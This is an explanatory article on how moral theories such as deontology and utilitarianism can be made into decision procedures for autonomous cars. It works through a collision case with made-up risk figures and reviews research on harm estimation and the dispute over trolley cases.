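# Ethical theories as decision procedures for autonomous cars

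## What it means for a car to judge an action permissible

Researchers in machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research, try to turn moral theories into procedures a computer can run. The field took shape in the early 2000s, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on it in 2005. Researchers start with an *ethical principle*, a rule from a moral theory that specifies which actions are acceptable, such as "maximise total welfare". They then *operationalise* it, which means restating it so that a computer can apply it to stated inputs. If they succeed, they have a *decision procedure*, a fixed series of steps that takes a situation and returns a verdict or a choice.

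Autonomous cars are a standard example in the field because driving distributes risk among people. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) gives stopping times from 100 km/h of about three seconds for a passenger car and about eight for a loaded tractor-trailer. Nobody can predict exactly what every nearby road user will do in that time, so some risk always remains, and the car's path and speed determine who bears it. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room reduces the risk to the cyclist but increases it for oncoming traffic. Goodall counts any such transfer of risk as an ethical decision. In a crash, a human has no time to make that decision, so the car's software must.

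A car "judges" a possible movement permissible when its software computes that the movement meets a condition that people took from a moral theory. The people who chose the condition and the inputs made the moral decision, usually long before the car reached the scene.

### Permissible, forbidden and obligatory

An action is *permissible* if it is morally allowed, *forbidden* if it is not permissible, and *obligatory* if leaving it undone is forbidden. *Deontic Logic* (2006), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the logic of duty and permission, traces this scheme back to William of Ockham. Each term can be used to define the other two. For example, if O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", then *p* is permissible when ¬O¬*p* holds (there is no duty to avoid it) and forbidden when O¬*p* holds. Every action is then exactly one of obligatory, forbidden, or optional (neither obligatory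 nor forbidden). Permissible actions include both the obligatory and the optional ones, and a permissible action need not be the best one available.

A car's software compares a limited list of manoeuvres. If a principle forbids all but one, that one is obligatory, because not doing it would mean doing something forbidden. If the principle allows several, it does not settle which of them the car should take. The principle might also forbid every manoeuvre on the list. The threefold division assumes that obligations never conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article shows, but here they do. A moving car cannot abstain, since even braking or holding its course is a manoeuvre, so its designers need a fallback for this case.

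Whether an action is permissible also depends on the principle in use. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) applies several principles to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch that diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. The utilitarian principle permits an option only if no alternative has greater overall utility. It permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining, so throwing the switch is obligatory. The Pareto principle permits an option unless another is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Given the same facts, it permits both options, so throwing the switch is optional.

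### Three families of moral theory

Philosophers commonly sort theories of right action into three families. In *deontology*, whether an action is right depends on the rules, rights and duties that bear on it. A deontologist can hold that a lie is wrong even when it would do more good than the truth. Alexander and Moore, in *Deontological Ethics*, class deontology as a theory of which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, in contrast to theories of what kind of person one should be. A deontological rule for driving might be "never drive on the pavement", whatever the driver hopes to achieve by doing so.

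*Consequentialism* is the view that an action's outcome determines whether it is right. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, under which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. A consequentialist has no objection in principle to driving on the pavement. Whether it is permissible depends on who is standing there and what would happen otherwise, so applying the theory relies heavily on forecasts.

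*Virtue ethics* starts from character, asking what a considerate or courageous person would do and why. A virtue is a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) warns against crediting anyone with a virtue because of one observed action. That makes the theory awkward to apply in software, which has to deal with one manoeuvre at a time.

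The families of ethical theory often agree about what to do but differ about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will say that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist will appeal to a rule, perhaps the golden rule of treating others as one would want to be treated, and a virtue ethicist will call the help charitable or benevolent. Each family treats a different idea as basic, though other families use that idea too. Virtue ethicists care about consequences, for example, and consequentialists have their own accounts of virtue.

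### Woodgate and Ajmeri's survey

Three families are too coarse for a programmer, who needs a particular principle. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2024), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, gives a broad inventory of the principles that computer scientists have tried to operationalise. The two University of Bristol researchers searched their university's library and Google Scholar in May 2022, January 2023 and February 2024 for works that pair terms from AI with terms from moral philosophy. The first search produced 3.74 million hits on Google Scholar. They looked at up to five pages of results, followed the citations in the papers that met their criteria, and widened the search whenever a paper mentioned a principle they had not yet listed. The three rounds yielded 57, 10 and 14 papers, 81 in all. Woodgate and Ajmeri acknowledge that they may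 have missed work beyond the fifth page, in other languages, or under keywords they did not think of.

The 21 principles form a tree. Three are the families themselves (deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics). Of the other 18, nine fall under deontology, nine under consequentialism and none under virtue ethics.

| Family | Principle | What it asks for | Versions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
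| Deontology | Egalitarianism | Treat people as equals by evening something out among them | Non-maleficence (equal harms), equality of opportunity, luck, autonomy |
| Deontology | Proportionalism | Give people rights in proportion to their contribution | Libertarian, desert-based |
| Deontology | Kantian ethics | Act only on reasons that all rational agents could act on; do not use people as means | None |
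| Virtue ethics | None | Act as a person of good character would | None |
| Consequentialism | Utilitarianism | Bring about the greatest total welfare | Act, hedonic act, rule |
| Consequentialism | Maximin | Make the worst-off person's position as good as possible | None |
| Consequentialism | Envy-freeness | Share things out so that nobody prefers another's share | None |
| Consequentialism | Doctrine of double effect | Allow harm only as an unintended side effect of a sufficiently large good | None |
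| Consequentialism | Do no harm | Cause no harm to others | Do no instrumental harm (no harm as a means) |

Some of these placements are debatable. The survey puts the doctrine of double effect under consequentialism, although the doctrine depends partly on what the agent intends and whether the act is acceptable in itself, neither of which is a consequence. The total of 21 also depends a good deal on how Woodgate and Ajmeri chose to classify the literature. Their preprint of the survey, *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022), covered 60 papers and had a tree with 25 nodes, with consequentialism and virtue ethics on a single large branch. They later read more papers but ended up with fewer principles.

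Woodgate and Ajmeri distinguish ethical principles from *AI principles*, their term for the aims that fill most published AI guidelines, such as fairness, transparency, accountability and safety. An AI principle is an end that developers should promote, but it doesn't specify how. An ethical principle can supply part of that instruction. In their example, a developer can promote fairness by applying egalitarianism, through a rule that opportunities must be equally open to all applicants. Similarly, the aim of making a car safe does not determine how much extra danger a passenger should bear to spare a pedestrian. The two kinds of principle overlap a little, since "non-maleficence" and "autonomy" appear both in the survey's list of AI principles and, with narrower meanings, in its tree of ethical principles.

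The finding most directly relevant to cars is that much of the research refers to "deontology" or "consequentialism" without specifying which type. Woodgate and Ajmeri cite work by Anderson and Anderson, by Cointe and colleagues, and by Greene and colleagues as examples, and argue that stating the principle precisely would allow a more exact implementation. A programmer asked for a "consequentialist" car could not start work, because minimizing total harm and putting the worst-off person in the best position are both consequentialist goals in the survey's tree, and they can require different actions. The term "deontological" also leaves open which rules apply and what happens when two of them conflict.

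The survey also says that ethical principles "determine the moral permissibility of concrete courses of action". *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, uses almost the same words, in a sentence that appears word for word in the 2017 robot paper by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel. The survey's 2022 preprint credits the 2019 paper and three other works. The 2024 version cites only a 2003 article by Bruce McLaren for the sentence, and cites Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel alongside McLaren in the conclusion. The change matters because the cited works have different aims. McLaren's program SIROCCO, as Goodall describes it, avoids moral judgements and suggests material relevant to an engineer's ethical problem. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel want a verdict, and they give a formal model that checks a whole plan of action against one named principle.

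The survey covers AI in general rather than cars. Its examples include language models, groups of interacting software agents, cryptocurrency trading and the fairness of classification algorithms. Vehicles appear only in the titles of a few works it cites, perhaps partly because its list of preferred journals and conferences includes none devoted to transport. Later experiments by the same researchers, reported in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025), used simulated berry harvesting. Evidence about how a principle performs in traffic therefore has to come from other researchers.

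### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

In a *top-down* design, programmers write an ethical principle directly into the machine. A car's programmers might enter the rule "never mount the pavement", or the instruction to choose whichever path carries the least total risk. Jeremy, one of the earliest programs in machine ethics, worked this way. It scored an action by multiplying the intensity, duration and probability of its effects, all of which the user had to estimate. An observer can identify the principle by reading such a program, which is useful after an accident. The drawback, according to Woodgate and Ajmeri, is that somebody has to encode a human understanding of a philosophical rule in a form that machines can use, and may lose or distort part of it.

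In a *bottom-up* design, the machine learns from observed human behaviour without being given moral rules. Developers could train a car on recordings of careful drivers so that it learns how much room they leave a cyclist. Noothigattu and colleagues, for example, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The machine may learn the wrong lesson, or learn the right one but be unable to extend it to cases missing from its training data. Because emergencies are rare, the missing cases are likely to be the ones that matter most for a car.

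*Hybrid* designs combine the two. MedEthEx, a medical program that Goodall describes, started with a list of duties written by people, then used machine learning on test cases, calibrated against expert judgement, to work out whether an action was right. A car might likewise have a fixed list of considerations and learned weights. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead turn ethical principles into rewards, which a program learns to collect by trial and error.

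Woodgate and Ajmeri's survey groups designs under eleven main principles, and it lists purely bottom-up designs for only three of them: deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. The survey's text classes a system by Dehghani and colleagues as top-down, but its table lists the system's utilitarian part as bottom-up, so the labels are best read as the ends of a scale.

### Where a moral judgement could enter the car

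Textbook accounts divide a self-driving car's software into four stages. *Perception* turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a picture of the scene, including lanes and cyclists. *Prediction* estimates where each road user will go next. *Planning*, done by the part of the software called the *planner*, chooses where the car itself will go. *Control* turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers now train a single neural network to do several of these jobs, which makes the boundaries between them harder to find.

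Moral choices can arise at the perception stage, before anything that looks like a moral decision. Goodall quotes a profile of Google's self-driving car team in which the engineers ask what should happen if a cat, a deer or a child runs into the road. A planner can treat a child differently from a cat only if the perception software can tell them apart. Somebody also has to decide how sure the software must be before it counts an uncertain shape as a person. If the software misses a pedestrian altogether, no principle applied later can protect that pedestrian.

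A car cannot always predict what other road users will do, so someone has to decide how cautious it should be. A pedestrian at the kerb may be waiting or about to step out. Goodall describes a driver who approaches a stopped queue at speed and swings into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks identical to the start of a rear-end collision. Taking evasive action every time would be impractical and dangerous, but a car that never did so would sometimes be hit. Whoever decides how readily the car reacts is distributing risk, even if the setting looks like a technical parameter.

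The planner is the obvious home for an ethical principle. It typically generates many candidate *trajectories*, possible paths of the car over the next few seconds together with their speeds, and picks one. A principle can act on this choice as a *constraint*, which rules a trajectory out, or as a *cost*, which counts against a trajectory and can be outweighed. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) has a formula for a general decision-making agent that contains both. With the notation slightly simplified, the agent in situation *s* takes an action *a*\* such that

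$$a^*(s) \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (s,a) \in \mathcal{AR}$$

Here *v*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, 𝒜 is the set of possible actions, and 𝒜ℛ is the set of admissible combinations of situation and action. The agent discards inadmissible actions and chooses the one with the highest value from the rest. If every action is admissible, the agent chooses by value alone and is purely consequentialist. If *v* is zero everywhere, it chooses by admissibility alone and is purely rule-based, so all admissible actions tie. A set of rules can therefore list every permissible trajectory without selecting the one the car needs to follow.

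Control involves the least moral judgement. It matters mainly because a car on a wet road may not follow the planned trajectory, so the planner has to work with probabilities.

### The worked case

One way to compare principles is to apply them to an invented traffic case. A cyclist has fallen in the lane ahead of an autonomous car with one passenger, and the car may be too close to stop in time. It can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the cyclist, mount the pavement where a pedestrian is standing, or steer into a barrier, which may injure the passenger.

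*Harm* is the estimated injury to a person in a collision, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Risk* is the probability of the collision multiplied by the harm it would do. All the numbers are invented for comparison and do not come from crash data.

| Manoeuvre | Person at risk | Probability of collision | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Cyclist | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Mount the pavement | Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
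| Steer into the barrier | Passenger | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

All other risks are zero. Braking, for instance, endangers neither the pedestrian nor the passenger, and the barrier endangers only the passenger. The case also assumes that the car has no fourth option and that its software has exact figures, which real software would not have. Goodall calls the trolley problem fairly straightforward compared with real driving, because it involves a single decision with known consequences, whereas real driving involves uncertainty about the future and even about the vehicle's own surroundings. The worked case falls between the two, because its outcomes are uncertain but their odds are known.

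The manoeuvres rank differently in each column. From lowest to highest, the order is pavement, lane, barrier by probability; barrier, lane, pavement by harm; and pavement, barrier, lane by risk. The pedestrian is the least likely of the three people to be hit but would suffer the worst injury, while the passenger is the most likely to be hurt but would have the mildest injury.

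## The information a moral judgement needs

The worked case gives the options, probabilities and harms. A real car's software has to work these out itself, and some principles need further information: what each manoeuvre would cause, which actions are bad in themselves, what the car's goal is and who created the danger. The amount of information a procedure needs depends on the theory behind it.

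*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. For each type of theory, it sets out the input, the criterion for judging that input and the mechanism that produces a verdict. Woodgate and Ajmeri repeat this scheme in their survey. The last column of the table applies the scheme to the fallen cyclist.

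| Theory | Input | Criterion | Mechanism | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The action, including mental states and consequences | Rules and duties | Check how well the action fits the rules | The manoeuvre, the rules of the road, perhaps the car's goal |
| Consequentialism | The action's consequences | Comparative well-being | Choose the greatest utility | Every manoeuvre, with its probabilities and harms |
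| Virtue ethics | Properties of the agent | Virtues | Put the virtues into practice | A description of a considerate driver |
| Particularism | The whole situation | Rules of thumb and precedents | Check the fit with them | The full scene and a stock of earlier cases |

Particularism is the view that no general rule settles every case, because a feature that matters in one situation may not matter in another. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe it but leave it out of their 21 principles.

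Deontology, unlike consequentialism, takes mental states as input. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who tries to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth because he is misinformed himself. A Kantian would still call John's action wrong, while a consequentialist would look mainly at the outcome, which was good.

The scheme is coarse, since two principles in the same row can need different information. In their 2022 preprint, Woodgate and Ajmeri found that every principle requires a definition of welfare, which might mean pleasure, satisfied preferences, income or the ability to do certain things. The worked case uses a narrower definition, freedom from injury. Some principles need more information. Luck egalitarianism, for instance, requires a measure of how far people's misfortunes are their own doing, so a car applying it would have to know whether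 the cyclist hit a pothole or was taking a needless risk. Proportionalism requires a measure of what each person has contributed, which is hard to define in a three-second emergency.

### Options and what they cause

A planner can only evaluate the options it has generated. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that samples many trajectories from the car's current state, in coordinates that follow the road, rather than choosing among three named manoeuvres. The car follows the best trajectory for one time step and then plans again. The density of the sampling matters morally because if the sample misses the only safe path, such as one between a cyclist and the kerb, the software will treat a collision as unavoidable.

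Arguably, the list needs only one entry. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that a car facing such a dilemma does best by making an emergency stop. On that view, the car in the worked case should brake in its lane, and no moral theory is needed to decide this. The case's invented numbers conflict with that view because they give braking the highest risk of the three options.

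Theories also differ in how many options a car must consider to judge one manoeuvre. The car can apply a rule against driving on the pavement without considering the alternatives. Utilitarianism requires it to compare each manoeuvre with all the others, so adding a better one to the list can make a previously permissible manoeuvre forbidden.

The software then needs a model of what each option causes. Lindner and colleagues use a *planning task*, a standard way of describing a problem to planning software, and add moral values to it. The table lists the parts of this model for the switch version of the trolley problem, as they encode it, and for one possible encoding of the worked case.

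| Part of the planning task | Trolley problem | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| State variables (what can change) | The one man, the five men, the tram's position, the lever | The cyclist, the pedestrian, the passenger, the car's position |
| The agent's own actions | Pull the lever, or do nothing | Brake, mount the pavement, steer into the barrier |
| Outside events | The tram advances at times 1 and 2 | The car's momentum carries it into whoever is in the way |
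| Start state | All alive, lever set towards the five | All unhurt, car approaching |
| Goal | The five men are alive | The cyclist is unhurt |
| Function *u* (moral values) | Five alive +5, five dead −5; one alive +1, one dead −1; all else 0 | Injured cyclist −0.6, pedestrian −0.9, passenger −0.25; all else 0 |

A *fact* in this scheme is a state variable with a particular value, such as "lever = left". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which may depend on the situation. Outside events happen at fixed times whether or not the agent acts. In the trolley problem, the bystander can pull the lever at time 0. At time 1 the tram moves onto the track set by the lever, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The software traces these steps to a final state and adds up the values assigned to the facts that hold in it. Pulling the lever gives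 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4.

Information about outside events lets the software separate the agent's contribution from everything else. Tolmeijer and colleagues list making this separation among the difficulties of consequentialism, because some outcomes would have happened whatever the agent did. With a planning task, the software can delete an action, run the events again and check whether the harm still occurs.

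Lindner and colleagues judge whole plans rather than single steps, because an action may lower utility for a moment and still be necessary for a much better result later. For example, a car could brake sharply and jolt its passenger to keep a safer route open. But judging only the final state leaves out any harm that the plan causes and then repairs, unless the modeller, who writes the planning task, adds a special fact to record that the harm happened.

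The trolley version always includes an empty action that changes nothing. A car at speed has no obvious equivalent, so the modeller has to decide whether "doing nothing" means keeping the current speed or braking in the lane. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes a car that stays on course as taking no action, even though it brakes hard. The judgement reached by any principle that distinguishes causing harm from allowing it will depend on how the modeller defines "doing nothing".

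### Collision probabilities

The planning task contains no probabilities. An event either injures the pedestrian or it doesn't, so the modeller has to decide how to treat a 0.1 chance of a collision. If every possible collision counts as certain, the barrier is the best option by the values in the table, with a loss of only 0.25. If a 0.1 chance counts as no collision, mounting the pavement carries no loss. The modeller could also give being endangered a value equal to minus the risk, and the pavement would then be the best option, at −0.09. The car applies the same utilitarian principle to the same scene in all three versions.

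Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, puts probability into the scoring itself. An automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate one, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash altogether if the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely, and causes a severe crash if it does not. Because one option can lead to several outcomes, Goodall scores a trajectory *X* by adding up over all of them:

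$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here *x* is a possible outcome, *s*(*x*) is its severity and *P*(*x* | *X*) is its probability if the vehicle takes trajectory *X*. The risk figures in the worked case are a simple instance, in which each manoeuvre has one bad outcome and any other outcome has a severity of zero. Goodall considers the options, outcomes and probabilities the hardest part technically, and the severity function the hardest part morally.

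Geisslinger and colleagues get their probabilities from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. For each future moment, the network gives a most likely position surrounded by a two-dimensional bell curve. The planner combines this curve with the shapes of the car and the other road user to calculate the probability that they will collide at that moment. A bell curve suits a pedestrian walking steadily along the kerb, but it fits less well when the pedestrian will either stay put or step out. The likely positions then form two clusters, and the middle of the curve may fall between them, where the pedestrian will not be.

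Geisslinger and colleagues give each person a single figure, the highest value of probability times harm along the trajectory. They do not add the values because the moments are not independent. A car on course to hit a cyclist in 1.2 seconds is probably also on course to hit the cyclist in 1.3 seconds, so a sum would count one collision many times. The maximum avoids this, but it ignores any additional chance of a collision at other moments.

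Geisslinger and colleagues' probabilities account for uncertainty about other people's movements but not for mistakes in detecting those people or controlling the car, a simplification they acknowledge. A planner also cannot require a collision probability of zero, because a robot held to that standard in a crowd would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Estimating harm from crash data

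The harm estimate has to be quick enough to compute for every sampled trajectory while the car is moving. Geisslinger and colleagues do it in two steps. They first calculate how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

$$v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2}$$

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

*A* and *B* are the two road users, *m* is mass, *v* is speed before the collision and *α* is the collision angle between their directions of travel. The first line gives *v*<sub>rel</sub>, the speed at which they approach each other. If two cars each travel at 10 metres per second, *v*<sub>rel</sub> is 0 when they move in the same direction and 20 when they meet head-on. The second line divides *v*<sub>rel</sub> between them according to mass to give Δ*v*, the change in each one's speed, which is larger for the lighter party. When a 1,500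 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The formula applies to two bodies that move on together after impact, which is only roughly true when a pedestrian goes over a bonnet.

The second step converts the change of speed into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

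*H* is the harm and *e* is the base of natural logarithms. The coefficient *c*₁ sets how steeply harm rises with the change of speed, *c*₀ sets where the rise begins, and *c*<sub>area</sub> adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The curve is S-shaped. With invented values of *c*₀ = 4, *c*₁ = 0.4 and *c*<sub>area</sub> = 0, a change of 5 metres per second gives a harm of 0.12, 10 gives 0.50 and 15 gives 0.88. Braking a little harder therefore reduces harm most in the middle of the curve and much less at either end.

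Geisslinger and colleagues find the real coefficients by logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a person suffers an injury of at least level 3 ("serious") on the scale crash researchers use to grade a person's worst injury. The data come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Crash Report Sampling System, a sample of crashes reported to the police. They fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

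Read strictly, a harm value of 0.6 means a 60% probability of at least a serious injury, given a collision, not an injury 60% as bad as the worst possible one. Multiplying it by the collision probability gives the overall chance of serious injury, which is 9% for the pedestrian in the worked case. Death and a survivable serious fracture count equally. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this level of abstraction partly because they did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But treating all serious injuries alike is still a position on how to compare them, and a planner that does so will not accept even a slightly higher chance of serious injury in exchange for a much lower chance of death.

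They also exclude age, gender and quality of life, in line with the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries. They leave out property damage because protecting people clearly takes priority. Leaving out age makes the estimate less accurate. Pickering and Burnham name the pedestrian's age, the type of vehicle and the speed of impact as the three main influences on injury, but hold age and vehicle type fixed to simplify the modelling and the ethics. A planner that used age could better predict the injury to an 80-year-old pedestrian, but it could also steer towards younger people because they are more likely to survive.

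Pickering and Burnham estimate harm differently for people outside and inside the car. For pedestrians, they use records of impact speeds and injuries. For occupants, they use a simplified model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris to predict how far the front of the car will crumple. They treat anything under 0.59 metres as low risk because the passenger cell stays intact. In their example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared over the last 10 metres and hits its target at 17.3 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would reduce the impact speed to about 15.5 metres per second. Braking depends on the tyres and road surface, so assumptions about them affect the injury estimate.

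Data on pedestrian collisions are limited. One British study that Pickering and Burnham use covered 108 collisions between vehicles and pedestrians, and another dates from 1980, when cars had very different fronts. Such studies are also easy to misread. In the 1980 study, 32.7% of severe injuries happened at impact speeds below 30 km/h, and an American study from 2013 found 31.7% below 32 km/h. These percentages partly reflect how common slow collisions are, so they do not mean that a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h has a one-in-three chance of severe injury. A planner needs to know how likely a severe injury is at a given speed.

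### How much an error matters

In the worked case, mounting the pavement has the lowest risk, followed by the barrier at 0.20. The pedestrian's harm is 0.9, so the barrier becomes the option with the least total risk once the chance of hitting the pedestrian exceeds 0.20 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. If a prediction network output 0.1 when the true chance was 0.25, the car would mount the pavement even though its own principle favoured the barrier.

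Other errors matter less, or only in combination. Even if the pedestrian's harm were 1, the highest possible value, the pavement would still have the lowest risk, at 0.10. With no other change, the passenger's harm would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.11 before the barrier had the lowest risk. But two smaller errors together can change which option has the lowest risk. If the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.15 and the passenger's harm is 0.15, the pavement has a risk of 0.135 and the barrier 0.12.

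A rule that forbids driving on the pavement gives the same answer for all of these values. This makes it robust against bad predictions, but the rule would also keep the car off the pavement if the chance of hitting anyone there were one in a million.

### Moral labels, goals and responsibility

Moral labels, unlike probabilities and harms, cannot be compared with what happens on the road. In the planning task they come from the function *u*, which assigns a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. The modeller supplies all of these numbers, and the software does not derive or check them.

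The footbridge version of the trolley problem shows how a verdict can depend on the labels given to actions. The only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Lindner and colleagues give the final states the same totals as in the lever case, 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing, but they give pulling a lever the value 0 and pushing a man the value −1. Their deontological principle permits a plan only if none of its actions has a negative value, so it permits pulling and forbids pushing. If the −1 were changed to 0, it would permit both. The judgement that pushing is wrong therefore comes from the modeller, who entered it at the start.

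The deontological test uses only the sign of an action's value, so it forbids mounting the pavement whether that value is −0.01 or −100. The utilitarian test ignores the values of actions and adds up the values of facts, so their size matters. Lindner and colleagues deliberately do not require the values of actions to agree with those of facts. A modeller can give an action a neutral value even if all its effects are bad, because for a deontologist an act may be good or bad regardless of its consequences.

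The modeller also specifies the goal. Applying a principle that forbids using someone's injury as a means requires knowing the plan's goal, because a harm can only be a means relative to some end. The encoding above gives the car the goal of keeping the cyclist unhurt, but the manoeuvre would look the same if the goal were "reach the destination" or "keep the passenger unhurt". An observer might try to find out a person's true intention, but a car's goal is whatever its designers specified. The same difficulty arises for Kantian tests, which examine an action together with the reason for it.

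Responsibility for the danger is harder to reduce to a number. Geisslinger and colleagues assign each road user a responsibility value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, which reduces the weight the planner gives to that person's risk. They exclude 1 because the planner would then ignore that person's risk entirely. Their method starts from the *reachable set*, the area a road user can get to in a given time within the limits of physics and the traffic rules. A road user is not responsible under the rules for a possible collision inside this area, but a person who gets to a collision point outside it has broken a rule. Drivers also bear a little responsibility for the mass they bring into traffic, however well they drive, and a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead is responsible because they had room to avoid it.

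In the worked case, neither the cyclist nor the pedestrian has broken a rule, but the car would break one by mounting the pavement. The method is less suited to judging excuses, because the sensors would record much the same movement for a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness and one who does so while fleeing an attacker, two examples mentioned by Geisslinger and colleagues. They also leave open how much responsibility each kind of violation should carry.

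Philosophers disagree about how responsibility should affect a car's decision. Goodall holds that a car should protect people who are at fault as well as its own occupants. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives responsibility a larger role. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, which would rule out swerving onto the pavement however low the risk there. Lawlor argues this even assuming that a bystander should divert the trolley.

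### The dispute over trolley cases

Lindner and colleagues test their definitions on trolley cases, in which every outcome is known. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that such cases are a poor model for programming cars. A bystander at a switch decides alone and on the spot, with only a few facts to consider, whereas groups of people decide long in advance how a car will respond and can consider many features of traffic. Trolley cases also exclude questions of moral and legal responsibility by stipulation, but those questions can't be set aside after a real crash. The bystander knows what will happen, while the people programming a car have to reason about risk, which Nyholm and Smids call "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". In Goodall's bridge case, for example, the vehicle can only predict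 whether the bus will correct its course.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that the assumptions behind trolley cases conflict. A car moving slowly enough to choose between victims could usually avoid hitting anyone, and a car moving too fast to avoid a collision would probably lack the control to choose. Himmelreich would rather look at mundane situations, such as how hard a car should brake as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian might step out.

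Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that a case can be informative even if it never occurs. No real gas consists of particles that take up no space, yet the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Keeling argues that trolley cases similarly isolate *morally relevant properties*, the features of an act that make it permissible or not.

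Keeling tests the view that avoiding harm is all that matters. Most people think that a trolley driver may steer away from five workers and kill one, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Each act kills one person and saves five, so something other than the amount of harm must explain the difference, perhaps the distinction between killing and letting die. Keeling then gives a driving case. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and an automated vehicle could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing them but deflecting the skid. If only harm mattered, the vehicle would have to do this. Keeling thinks that it may brake instead.

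The answer to the objection about risk relies on the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. The car should choose the action *a* that gives the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Each *ω* is a way the world might be, such as "the pedestrian steps out", and *cr* is the car's degree of belief that the world is that way. The outcome of the action in that world is *x*, and *u* gives its moral value. Uncertainty affects *cr*. Trolley cases are relevant only to *u*, which the car needs whether or not it is certain about the outcome. Keeling's *u* can also depend on how an outcome came about, so killing a pedestrian may count as worse than letting one die.

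This is a good answer to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant. Keeling does not say that they are sufficient, and he accepts that they omit responsibility and any special duty to passengers. They also omit the delay and discomfort that a car has to weigh against a small risk at an ordinary crossing, so Himmelreich's complaint that they are too narrow still holds.

The harder problem is whether exposing someone to danger matters in itself. Suppose the car mounts the pavement and misses the pedestrian. Nobody is injured, but the pedestrian might reasonably object to having faced a 0.1 chance of injury for a stranger's benefit. Keeling's outcomes are broad enough to include the fact that someone was endangered. A trolley case cannot show how much that fact should weigh, because everyone in it is either certain to be hit or certain to be safe.

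## Rules and duties as constraints on driving

The simplest deontological procedure works entirely from the moral labels that a modeller gives to actions. Lindner and colleagues define it for a plan π = ⟨*a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁⟩, a series of actions that the agent performs in order. The plan is permissible if and only if

$$u(a_i) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i = 0, \dots, n-1$$

A plan is permitted only if none of its actions has a negative label. Good actions cannot make up for a bad one, so a plan with ten actions labelled +5 and one labelled −1 is forbidden.

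In the worked case, each manoeuvre is a plan with a single action. Suppose three modellers label them. One thinks driving on the pavement is wrong in itself, another thinks steering and braking are morally neutral, and a third thinks every manoeuvre wrongly endangers somebody.

| Manoeuvre | Pavement driving is wrong | All manoeuvres are neutral | All manoeuvres are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0, permissible | 0, permissible | −1, forbidden |
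| Mount the pavement | −1, forbidden | 0, permissible | −1, forbidden |
| Steer into the barrier | 0, permissible | 0, permissible | −1, forbidden |

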